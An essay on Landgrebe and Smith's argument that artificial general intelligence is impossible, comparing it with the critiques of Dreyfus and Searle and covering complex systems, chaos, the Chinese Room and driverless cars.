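# Barry Smith's case against artificial general intelligence compared with Dreyfus, Searle and Penrose

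## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that general AI is impossible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would equal or exceed human intelligence. It contrasts with "narrow" AI, which does well at particular tasks such as translation or chess. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody will ever build an AGI, because the mathematical models it would need cannot exist.

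Jobst Landgrebe founded Cognotekt, a German company that has supplied AI systems for insurance claims and medical billing since 2013. Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo who works on ontology, the study of what kinds of things there are. In a review of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) calls it the collaboration of an engineer and a philosopher. Hastings (2024) points out in *In Our Own Image* that the first edition appeared in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument.

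Three earlier critics of AI reached related conclusions for different reasons. Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human skill does not consist in following rules, so rule-based programs would never match it. John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could give all the right answers by manipulating symbols and still understand nothing. Roger Penrose argued from 1989 onward that for any consistent set of computational rules, mathematicians can see the truth of a statement that cannot be proved from those rules, and that human thought therefore goes beyond computation. Landgrebe and Smith themselves compare their case with Dreyfus's, under the heading "A new affaire Dreyfus?", but they base it on the theory of complex systems.

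### The argument step by step

The foreword to the first edition contains the argument in a simplified form. Paraphrased, it runs:

- **A1.** An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
- **A2.** Engineers could achieve this only by emulating the human neurocognitive system in software.
- **B1.** To emulate a system, they would need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
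- **B2.** Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- **B3.** The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- **B4.** So nobody can emulate it in software.
- **C.** So an AGI is impossible.

A1 follows from the definition of AGI. Landgrebe and Smith define an AGI as an AI that either has at least human-level intelligence or copes with problems in the human world about as well as people do. The second condition concerns only results, which a machine might in principle achieve by any means. According to A2, however, only software that copies what the brain and nervous system do would be good enough.

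B1 is a claim about engineering. Anyone who builds a device to meet a requirement needs a way to predict how it will behave. Landgrebe and Smith ask for a model that is "synoptic and adequate", meaning that it covers all the relevant behaviour well enough to engineer from. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, says the model's predictions must be accurate enough to rely on in the context for which someone needs them. A weather forecast falls short of this standard. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, describe it as a partial emulation of the weather, and they think that machines can at best partially emulate the human mind.

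B2 would hold on any hardware, however fast, because the obstacle is mathematical. As for B3, few neuroscientists would deny that the brain is complex in the ordinary sense. Landgrebe and Smith add that its workings have resisted mathematical treatment, citing the standard textbook, *Principles of Neural Science*, whose 1,696 pages contain almost no mathematics. This is good evidence about the present state of neuroscience, though weaker evidence about how the field will develop.

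They infer from C that the "Singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, is also impossible, because an AGI would have to bring it about.

Landgrebe and Smith compare C with the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. They argue that any new mathematics that could make AGI possible would have to go further than Newton and Leibniz's invention of the calculus. They add that no proposal for such an advance is in sight, and that Feynman and Heisenberg both concluded that none would come. The comparison is stronger than these reasons warrant. A perpetual motion machine would break a known law of physics, whereas the failure of past attempts and the judgement of eminent physicists do not rule out such an advance. A year earlier, in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), Landgrebe and Smith had themselves confined the claim to the mathematics that exists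 today, and allowed that a fundamental transformation of mathematics and physics might change this.

### Logic systems and complex systems

B2 and B3 depend on what counts as complex. Landgrebe and Smith call a system a "logic system" if people can model and predict its behaviour with standard mathematics. Every machine is a logic system, and the solar system is approximately one if we consider only gravitation. Organisms, the weather and human societies are complex systems. In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith distinguish the two kinds by three properties.

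The first is the phase space, the set of all states a system can be in, as defined by the variables that describe it. These variables stay the same in a logic system, but in a complex system new ones appear and old ones vanish. A child who learns to walk, swim or play tag acquires a new dimension of behaviour, which a model using only the old variables cannot describe even imprecisely.

Ergodicity is the second property. In the long run, an element of an ergodic system spends time in each region of the phase space in proportion to that region's size, so a long enough record is a fair sample of what the system does. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a steam engine, whose pistons repeatedly pass through all their possible positions and whose driver can regulate the locomotive's speed through the boiler pressure. They contrast this with a group of children in a school playground, where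 patterns form but can break up at any time, for an open-ended number of reasons, so no amount of watching yields a law.

A gamble that Landgrebe and Smith (2026) take from the physicist Ole Peters in *Why machines will still not rule the world* shows how a record can mislead. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, which suggests growth of 5% per round. But a single player who keeps playing meets both factors about equally often, so the typical factor per round is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible players who began with $100 is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents. The process is non-ergodic because the average over many players differs from the average over one player's history. Anyone who knows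 the two factors can still model the gamble. Landgrebe and Smith accept this but say that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, which lack such a regular rule. Their case against modelling therefore needs irregularity as well as non-ergodicity.

The third property is dependence on context. The solar system would behave the same if it were moved a few light weeks closer to Alpha Centauri, but a housefly behaves quite differently once it is stuck behind a window pane. Animals that can adapt to a new setting behave erratically while they adapt.

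A human conversation has all three features. New topics and intentions come up as it proceeds, earlier conversations are an unreliable guide to it, and the sense of a remark depends on who makes it and when. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith 2019) rested its whole argument on this case. It argued that an AGI would have to be able to hold a conversation, but that there can be no mathematical model of human dialogue, and so no program that implements one. The 2021 paper set a much lower standard, an insect's ability to find its way about and stay alive, and concluded that engineers cannot reach even that, while the book names crows as the standard.

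In 2024, answering critics, the two authors gave a longer list of seven properties. Complex systems:

1. evolve, gaining new elements and new kinds of behaviour;
2. have elements whose interactions depend on the elements themselves;
3. are subject to several forces that overlay one another;
4. are non-ergodic;
5. are driven, in that energy keeps flowing through them;
6. depend on their context;
7. show deterministic chaos in their observable behaviour.

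Any one of these properties is enough to make a system complex, while a logic system has none of them. The same object can change from one kind of system to the other. Smith (2024) writes in *LLMs and practical knowledge* that the Chernobyl power station was a non-complex system in normal operation and became complex with the power surge of 26 April 1986.

### Why language models do not alter the case

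Landgrebe and Smith take their definition of intelligence from the German philosopher Max Scheler. On this view, a living thing behaves intelligently when it responds in a meaningful and fitting way to a situation that is new both to it and to its species. The response must also come suddenly, without trial and error and independently of earlier attempts. By this definition, a program that beats every human player at Go is not intelligent, because it cannot solve a kind of problem that is new to it.

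This is why the success of neural networks has not changed Landgrebe and Smith's minds. They argue that a trained network is still an algorithm running on a computer, and so a logic system, even though it learned from examples and engineers sometimes describe it as something nobody designed. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, is complicated because it has 175 billion parameters, but it is not complex in their sense because the parameters and the operations on them stay fixed after training.

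The training examples are also a problem. Training adjusts a network until its average error on the examples is small. That average is a guide to future errors only if future cases come from the same statistical distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. On their view, even a large sample of past conversations is unrepresentative, and a model fitted to it will eventually encounter an exchange that its training did not prepare it for. They make the same point about self-driving cars in the 2021 paper. A flock of birds may fly low across the road just as a child runs after a ball, and the training data may contain nothing similar.

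A 1989 theorem shows that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Defenders of neural networks can argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network must come close to it. Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but point out that it does not guarantee that training will find such a network. It also applies only to a fixed function on a bounded domain, and they deny that human behaviour is a fixed function.

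Landgrebe and Smith also distrust the test scores that developers offer as evidence of general ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions without working them out, presumably because the solutions had been in the training data. Leaked solutions raise scores, while some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a bad test does not show the ability to be absent, and that models still achieve measurable, if more modest, results on tests that guard against leaks. They still expect tests built on constantly renewed, unseen material to show that machines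 fail at whatever their training did not contain. Results on leak-resistant tests already count against the strongest form of this prediction.

Smith's position on language has shifted a little. In his 2024 paper, he includes producing and interpreting language, along with chess and Go, among the few intellectual tasks that narrow AI has already shown it can do. He still lists conversation between human beings as a complex system, and writes that "nothing has changed in our arguments" since ChatGPT.

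Landgrebe and Smith therefore leave the argument unchanged in the second edition and add material around it. Both editions have three parts, on the human mind, the limits of mathematical models, and the limits and potential of AI. The second part gains a chapter on the status of physics, meant to show how incomplete our models of nature are. Landgrebe and Smith also apply the argument to large language models, discuss practical intelligence (knowing how to do something, as opposed to knowing that something is the case), reject the idea that we live in a simulation, and propose renaming "AI ethics" the ethics of human uses of AI. Both editions close with an optimistic chapter on what narrow AI can still achieve.

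### Forecasting a system and running it

According to B1, an emulation needs a model that enables prediction. "Prediction" can mean two things here, and a simple example of chaos shows the difference.

Suppose a rule turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994, and it never settles down. If one writes x as sin²θ, the rule doubles the angle θ, because 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²2θ. An error in the starting value therefore also doubles, on average, at each step. If someone measures the starting value with an error of one ten-millionth, then after 23 steps the error has grown by a factor of 2²³, or about 8.4 million. It is then nearly as large as the whole range from 0 to 1, which makes the forecast worthless. A measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten steps.

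Although forecasting this system is hopeless, running one like it is easy. The rule fits on one line of code, and a computer can apply it indefinitely. The run will soon diverge from any particular sequence it was supposed to track, but it will wander in the same way, with the same long-run frequencies.

An AGI would have to behave as well as people generally do, not do exactly what a particular person would have done on a given occasion, and a running system is enough for that. If "prediction" in B1 means forecasting, chaos supports B2 very well, but B1 sets a stricter condition than emulation requires. If it means running a system, B1 is much more plausible, but chaos no longer supports B2.

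Landgrebe and Smith lean towards the weaker sense when they are being careful. Smith explains in a note that "predicting" includes "generating", so a chatbot's reply counts as a prediction. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can obtain a complex system's equations, parameters and initial conditions in the first place, and write that they do not claim its dynamics to be "uncomputable once known". Simulating the brain from basic physics would require specifying the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. The example above does not refute this claim, because its rule was given at the outset and its phase space never changes.

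In the same essay, though, they add that even an exact simulation of one brain would inherit the forecasting problem and fail to predict an open environment. This brings back the stronger sense. But a human brain has the same forecasting problem and, by their own account, copes with it.

The argument depends on A2 as much as on B1. Even if B1 to B4 are all true and nobody can ever copy the brain in software, AGI is still possible if some other design could cope with the human world about as well as people do, which is all that the second half of the definition requires. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject such designs. The 2021 paper suggests why: an agent of any design has to deal with surroundings full of complex systems, which its designers cannot model either. Simon treats this as an argument from coping, separate from the argument from emulation, and Landgrebe and Smith have replied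 that the coping argument as he states it is his and not theirs. Without some version of it, however, A2 has little support, since the impossibility of copying a brain does not by itself show that AGI requires a copy.

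## Dreyfus: skill, the body and the limits of rules

In the early 1960s Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT when students told him that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, recounts that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked, then hired him to assess the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He concluded that their programs solved specific problems but gave no insight into intelligence itself, and RAND released his report over their objections. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, answered that no program could yet play even amateur chess.

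Dreyfus drew his alternative from phenomenology, a school of philosophy that starts by describing experience as people live it. The phenomenologists Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty held that people find their way around a world of tools, tasks and other people long before they have any theory of it.

### Why rules need further rules

Early AI was "symbolic". Programmers represented facts as symbols and wrote rules for deriving new symbols from them. Newell and Herbert Simon held that a large enough system of this kind could be organised to show general intelligence, and that anything intelligent would turn out to be such a system. According to Brey, Dreyfus found four assumptions behind this programme:

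- **Biological:** the brain processes symbols, much as computer hardware runs a program.
- **Psychological:** human thinking consists in manipulating symbols by formal rules.
- **Epistemological:** people can express everything they know in rules that do not depend on context.
- **Ontological:** the knowable world consists of separate, definite facts.

Dreyfus attacked the epistemological assumption hardest, because symbolic AI could still work if the psychological assumption were false. If all knowledge can be expressed as rules, a machine can reproduce intelligent behaviour even though people do not think by following rules.

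The difficulty is in applying the rules. Brey gives the example of the word "hot", which can mean high in temperature or spicy. A program needs a rule for choosing between the meanings, perhaps "if the text is about a peppery dish, choose spicy". But a text about Mexican food may also mention a plate that is hot from the oven, so the program needs a second rule for when to apply the first, and so on without end.

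Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, makes the same point about "frames", a proposal by Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory. A frame lists the facts that normally matter in a typical situation, such as a birthday party. A program has to identify the situation as a birthday party before it can use that frame, and it needs another frame to do so. Minsky thought that a few million stored facts would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus replied that the hard part was knowing which of them mattered at a given moment. People betting on a horse usually consider its age, jockey and past races. If they learn that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner, they can see that this matters too, though nobody would have listed it beforehand.

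A programmer can always stop the regress by making some rules apply mechanically, as they do in every working program, but the program then handles only the contexts its programmer foresaw. Dreyfus's argument is therefore strong evidence that hand-written rules will be brittle in everyday life, but it does not prove that no program could do better.

### Skilled coping and the body

On Dreyfus's account, people escape the regress because they do not start from a stock of neutral facts. When a classroom gets too warm, a teacher responds to the windows and ignores the chalk dust in the corners. Past experience has already shaped how the room looks to the teacher, who therefore does not have to work out separately what is relevant. Dreyfus called this kind of skilled response "coping". Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, explain that for him it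 requires no mental representation of the goal. Dreyfus liked to cite the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and realised it only a moment later.

What stands out to someone also depends on their body's size, needs and ways of moving. Brey finds Dreyfus unclear about whether intelligence always requires a body or only requires one to develop. The first claim is implausible for abstract reasoning, which people keep when they lose the use of their limbs. The developmental claim is more plausible, since children first use words and numbers for things they can see and handle.

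Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, dismissed these arguments in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as proof that the task was impossible. Dreyfus wrote, for example, as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. He also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the time, without considering what one a million times larger might do. Papert also rejected introspection as evidence. He argued that the experience of playing chess doesn't show how a machine must play it, just as someone looking at a clear blue sky sees no sign of the separate cells in the retina. He added that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press.

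Papert was right about the logic, but Dreyfus was closer to the truth about symbolic AI, at least outside formal domains such as chess. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, tried to write down common sense in over a million assertions, but by 2001, Brey reports, nobody expected it to solve machine translation or the other main problems of language understanding. The programs that now interpret "hot" correctly learned to do so from enormous amounts of text, without hand-written rules. Their success supports both Dreyfus's diagnosis of such rules and Papert's warning about size.

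### Did Dreyfus think machine intelligence impossible?

Dreyfus came close to saying so in 1965. He divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that digital computers could manage only two. Progress on the other two, he said, would require computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example.

Neural networks changed his view. These systems learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, and engineers usually simulate them on ordinary digital computers. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother wrote that networks do not depend on the false assumption that every domain has a theory. But they had doubts about how networks generalise. A network has to treat new cases as the same kind as its examples, and what counts as the same kind depends on a human sense of what is reasonable. If designers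 restrict the generalisations it can make, it has only the intelligence they built in for one context. The brothers suggested that, to share our sense of what is reasonable, a network might need the size and structure of a brain, human needs and emotions, and a humanlike body, and that building one "may be just too hard".

By 2007 several researchers had tried to build AI on Heidegger's ideas or similar ones. Rodney Brooks's robots at MIT relied on their sensors instead of an internal model of the world. Dreyfus thought this an important advance, but the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman, played a computer game by treating objects according to their role in the action, such as a block of ice to kick. Its programmers, too, had decided in advance what could matter.

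Dreyfus had more hope for the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit recognises smells. In this model, activity across the brain settles into one of several stable patterns, called attractors, shaped by past experience. Each sniff collapses the whole set of attractors and rebuilds it, so what the animal has learned affects how it interprets the next smell. Freeman ran his model on a computer, and Dreyfus accepted that it might explain how brains pick out what is significant. But he thought an intelligent program would still need a model of a body, desires and cultural background like ours, and that such detailed models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

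This is a judgement about what is practical. Gehrman and Schwenkler read even Dreyfus's earlier critique as aiming only to describe human reason at least as plausibly as the computer model does. The judgement now looks too pessimistic. In 2001 Brey could still write that no program was able to answer open-ended questions about a text. Language models now do this routinely, without bodies or needs. A defender of Dreyfus can reply that they learn from what people with bodies have written, but that would still mean a machine can acquire much common sense from text.

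### What Smith took from this tradition

Smith was writing about these questions long before he worked with Landgrebe. His *Knowing How vs. Knowing That* (1988) introduces a collection on practical knowledge that he edited with the philosopher J. C. Nyíri. The title comes from a 1945 paper by Gilbert Ryle, who denied that intelligent action always needs an inner act of considering propositions. Smith discusses Merleau-Ponty at greatest length. Someone who has learned to write on paper can immediately write the same words on a blackboard, although this uses different muscles. Human learning leads to fitting new behaviour in unfamiliar circumstances, which drill alone cannot produce because it only reproduces earlier responses.

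He draws on Michael Polanyi to explain the role of skill in science. An expert's commentary helps trainee radiologists learn to see structures in an X-ray, but they can follow the commentary only as they begin to see the structures. No set of explicit rules could replace this kind of training.

In discussing AI, Smith sets out the five levels of skill that the Dreyfus brothers described in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A novice follows rules that ignore context. An advanced beginner also recognises things as wholes, such as the bark of a particular dog, without being able to say how. Competent performers have learned too many rules to apply at once, so they organise them under a plan. Proficient performers recognise entire situations and respond to them directly. Experts normally do what works without following rules or making decisions. The Dreyfus brothers argued that rule-based programs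 could become competent but not expert.

Smith concluded cautiously that computer models built on a purely theoretical idea of knowledge "may be incapable" of approaching human adaptability, and he left it as a "big question" whether a machine could ever learn from the whole range of experience. The distinction in his title reappears in his later work with Landgrebe, as do two other themes. One is his stress on unfamiliar circumstances, which fits the definition of intelligence they later took from Scheler. The other is his description of conversation as a series of small problems that each speaker solves on the spot. But he also called speech largely automatic and a speaker's replies "more or less predictable", which is in some tension with the later claim that nobody can model a conversation.

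### From Heidegger to complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith bring up Dreyfus in their foreword because even friendly audiences tell them they are repeating the mistake of earlier sceptics. They answer that Dreyfus was not mistaken, and that symbolic AI had to fail because the logical form in which we state our thoughts is only the end product of a tiny part of our mental activity. They think he lacked the right kind of argument, so they replace Heidegger's philosophy with the mathematics of complex systems. They also extend his conclusion to neural networks and any other AI software that anyone might invent.

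This wider claim answers an objection to Dreyfus from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, reports their suggestion that the title of *What Computers Can't Do* should have referred only to rule-based systems that do not learn. If no algorithm can model the brain, it makes no difference whether the algorithm learns or how large the computer is, so Papert's complaint about size fails as well. But Landgrebe and Smith must prove much more than Dreyfus, who had only to show that written rules do not cover every case.

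Landgrebe and Smith also have to reject things that Dreyfus accepted. If Freeman's model captures how a brain finds significance, a computer can capture something essential about a complex system, but Landgrebe and Smith allow only partial models of such systems. Dreyfus compared Brooks's robots to ants. Landgrebe and Smith think engineers cannot reach even an insect-level standard, which they take from Brooks's own goal for his robots and which includes reproduction as well as staying alive. They also think a humanlike body would not help, because a robot with a body is still a machine with a fixed set of variables.

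Phenomenology remains in the background of Landgrebe and Smith's work. In their 2021 paper they criticise a definition by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who measures an agent's intelligence by the rewards it can expect across many environments. He weights each environment by 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count most. Landgrebe and Smith object that a fixed description of the environment leaves out active perception, as when a predator follows its prey from one setting to another. They cite Merleau-Ponty and the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals perceive by exploring.

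They take the idea that human beings, unlike other animals, have no environmental niche from Scheler and the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen. People can think about any subject, place or time because they can treat things as objects independent of their own needs. Dreyfus instead emphasised that this kind of detached thinking depends on practical involvement, and in 2007 he set aside what is special to humans to study how things have significance for humans and animals alike.

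Fjelland places Landgrebe and Smith's book in the phenomenological tradition that runs from its founder, Edmund Husserl, through Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty to Dreyfus. He says that they mention Dreyfus only in passing but show that he was basically right. His example is the pause before a reply, whose proper length depends on whether the speakers are at a cocktail party or a memorial dinner. Husserl had accused Galileo of mistaking a mathematical picture of the world for the world itself. Landgrebe and Smith make a similar point in the language of physics when they say that complex systems obey natural laws but that we cannot use those laws to model them.

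In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Jonathan Simon instead places Landgrebe and Smith in the line of Gibson and the philosophers Tim van Gelder and Evan Thompson. Van Gelder argued in the 1990s that the mind is less like a computer than like James Watt's governor, which regulates a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, weights on the governor swing outwards and reduce the flow of steam, which slows the engine down again. The engine and governor continuously affect each other, and neither calculates anything. Simon's reading explains how people could cope without computing, but not why nobody could simulate them. Engineers can model a governor and its engine very well, and Landgrebe and Smith use the steam engine as an example of a logic system. They also need to claim that the connections between people and their surroundings are too irregular to model.

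### The coping argument

Simon presumes that "coping" means for Landgrebe and Smith what it meant for Dreyfus. He reconstructs an argument from it:

1. No computation can adequately and synoptically model certain complex systems.
2. We cope.
3. If our brains are computers, we cope if and only if we adequately and synoptically model some of these systems, namely those in our surroundings.
4. So our brains are not computers.

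He objects that "coping" changes its meaning between the second and third steps. If it means doing as well as someone who had adequate models of the surroundings, then people do not cope, as hurricanes and stock market crashes show. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, points out that imperfect computer models are arguably our best means of dealing with hurricanes. If coping means only getting by as people actually do, then rough models may be enough, and the third step fails.

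Landgrebe and Smith disown the argument, agree that it has a flaw and leave Simon to repair it. Disowning it is fair as far as the book goes. Simon says he takes the argument from the 2021 paper, but that paper's conclusion is about what engineers can build, not whether brains are computers. However, Landgrebe and Smith also call the first premise false "for all the reasons presented in our book". That premise is the book's central thesis, so the remark looks like a slip.

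Dreyfus's sense of the word creates a further difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith. The teacher in his example opens a window without predicting the weather or modelling the classroom. If people can cope in this way without a model of their surroundings, it is not obvious why a machine should need one, and Brooks designed his robots to work without one. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that engineers still need a model to design the machine's responses. How complete that model must be is partly a matter for experiment.

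### Driverless cars as a test

Driving provides such an experiment. Landgrebe and Smith define an agent as an artefact that senses events in an open environment and acts on them. A self-driving car is an agent under this definition, but an airport train on its own track is not. They contrast the car with a missile defence system, which can rely on Newton's laws because incoming missiles have a fixed set of variables. A car in downtown San Francisco does not face a fixed set. They argue that its training data has gaps and that engineers cannot define suitable rewards for it.

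In June 2024 Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in San Francisco to the general public. A machine can therefore work in the setting Landgrebe and Smith chose without a complete model of it. This counts against arguing that an agent cannot do the job because its training data can never be fully representative. It does not refute their denial of insect-level intelligence, because Brooks's standard includes staying alive and reproducing. People charge and repair the taxis, which keep to a mapped area and can get guidance from remote staff. Landgrebe and Smith also expect narrow AI to be useful in dealings with living things, and they can count driving as one such use.

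Crash rates can show whether the cars drive as well as people, but comparing rates of fatal crashes takes a long time. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. If a fleet covers n miles without a death, its true death rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than average. Injuries are much more common, so injury rates can be compared sooner. The calculation assumes that future miles will resemble past ones, which Landgrebe and Smith deny for open environments. But every estimate of how safely people drive makes the same assumption, so it is no reason to distrust the cars' figures more than those for human drivers.

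Even an excellent safety record would show competence at only one task. Landgrebe and Smith cite the way ants or termites adapt when they colonise a house as an example of what reward-trained networks cannot do. A general-purpose robot that could enter an unfamiliar house and deal with whatever it found there would test their claim more directly than a driverless taxi.

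## Searle: behaviour, understanding and simulation

Dreyfus doubted that programs could do what skilled people do, while John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, asked what would follow if they could. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he accepted "weak AI", in which the computer is a tool for testing theories about the mind. He rejected "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them.

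### The Chinese Room

Searle's example of strong AI was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people infer that he did not eat it, although the story does not mention this. Schank's program could draw the same conclusion from a "script", a store of general information about restaurants.

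Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand:

1. He is alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing. They call these a script, a story and questions, but he does not know that.
3. He follows rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes and handing other characters back.
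4. He and the people who write the rules become so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
5. He also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way.

His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English ones. To answer in Chinese, he does everything that a computer running the program would do. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. The program has a syntax (rules for arranging symbols), but the symbols mean nothing to whoever or whatever applies the rules. Running the program does not supply "intentionality", the feature of beliefs and desires that makes them about something.

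### Three replies

Searle had tried the argument on AI researchers before he published it, and he answered their objections in the same paper.

According to the systems reply, the man is part of a larger system that includes the rules and the paper he works on, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Searle adds that if suitable inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

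Searle also mocked the idea that a man who knows no Chinese could understand it in combination with "bits of paper". Critics argued in a letter to The New York Review of Books that this remark showed he had misunderstood the systems reply. They had a point, because Searle assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. But a laptop can simulate an old games console, and the simulated console runs games that the laptop cannot run directly. The scale of the task also makes our intuitions unreliable. GPT-3 needs roughly 350 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word. A person doing one per second would need about 11,000 years for each word, and it is hard to be confident about what such a process would understand.

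In the robot reply, the computer controls a robot with a camera and limbs, so its symbols have causal links to the things they stand for. Searle says that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera and some that he hands back move the legs, but he does not know this and understands no more than before. This answer works only if his own lack of understanding shows that the whole system lacks it too, so it depends on his answer to the systems reply.

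In the brain simulator reply, the program reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle imagines a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand them. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anything wet. His opponents can answer that a simulated calculator still gives correct sums. The thought experiment does not settle whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic.

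### Computation and the dollar bill

Ten years later Searle decided that he had conceded too much in the Chinese Room by assuming that a computer really manipulates symbols. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) argued that even this is observer dependent, meaning that it is true only because of how people treat the machine. A computer contains voltages, which count as 0s and 1s because someone assigns those values to them. If people may assign them freely, he says, the moving molecules in the wall behind him are running the word processor WordStar. He accepts that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between states. But he thinks that computation would still need an interpreter, just as a naturally formed object shaped like a chair would function as a chair only for people who used it as one.

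Searle repeated this argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), which Landgrebe and Smith cite in their book. They illustrate it with a dollar bill, which without observers would still exist as a piece of paper but would not be money. In the same way, they argue, a computer's operations are purely physical, and any mental significance comes from us. They add that a piece of paper people treat as a dollar very probably is worth a dollar, whereas a machine people treat as conscious is not necessarily conscious.

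*Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) disputes Searle's claim that a computer's symbols are less than fully real. The stricter definition Searle mentions gives his critics some support, because the causal relations between a machine's states exist whether or not anyone interprets them. This dispute matters little for AGI, because a driverless taxi stops at a red light even if its computations are observer dependent. Searle's argument may help to show that machines have no minds, but it does not show that there is any limit on what they can do.

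### "One step further"

Searle grants, for the sake of argument, that a program could answer exactly as a speaker does. Landgrebe and Smith deny that it could. In their 2019 paper they say they go "one step further" than the Chinese Room because they reject the idea of a computer that could emulate human conversation. If they are right, nobody could write the rules that Searle's thought experiment assumes.

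They describe the Chinese Room as an argument that machines "cannot emulate consciousness". This is inaccurate because Searle was writing about understanding and intentionality, and he mentions consciousness only in passing. He also does not deny that a machine could emulate understanding and intentionality, but argues that even a perfect emulation would not have them.

The AI researcher Walid Saba (2022) shows a similar confusion in his review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. He places the book in a line of sceptical arguments that includes the Chinese Room and Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, and calls it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". Saba uses "strong AI" as an older name for AGI. In Searle's sense, the term concerns whether a program understands anything, while one half of Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI concerns only how well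 a machine copes. Searle could consistently accept a machine that did every job better than people, provided nobody claimed that it understood what it was doing.

In 1990 Searle thought it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain in the same sense as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. Landgrebe and Smith seem to contradict him in *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, where they use the weather and the stock market as examples of systems that equations cannot capture. But Searle's claim covers only what people can describe precisely enough as a series of steps, and he does not say how accurate the simulation would be. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could describe the brain that precisely.

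Landgrebe and Smith also borrow from Searle in their 2019 paper. They use "identity" to mean the whole pattern of habits, abilities and intentions that a person brings to a conversation. They compare it with what Searle calls the Background, which he says comes from a person's relations to the world and is also a matter of neurophysiology. They conclude that a machine can offer only a lifeless imitation of dialogue because it has no life history.

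### The argument from dialogue

The 2019 argument needs two claims: that an AGI must be able to converse, and that no machine can.

For the first, Landgrebe and Smith consider the work an AGI might do. A robot moving goods would have to understand warnings and instructions, an office system would have to understand documents, and a telephone agent would have to talk. These examples show that an AGI needs to understand language, but not that every AGI must converse as people do. Landgrebe and Smith themselves allow that the robot could answer with stock phrases such as "Yes, master".

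They give three reasons for the second claim. First, dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. For instance, it lacks the Markov property, because what happens next depends on more than the present state. Second, dialogues vary so much that there could never be enough training data. Third, speakers leave much of their meaning implicit, and a machine cannot fully recover it from the words.

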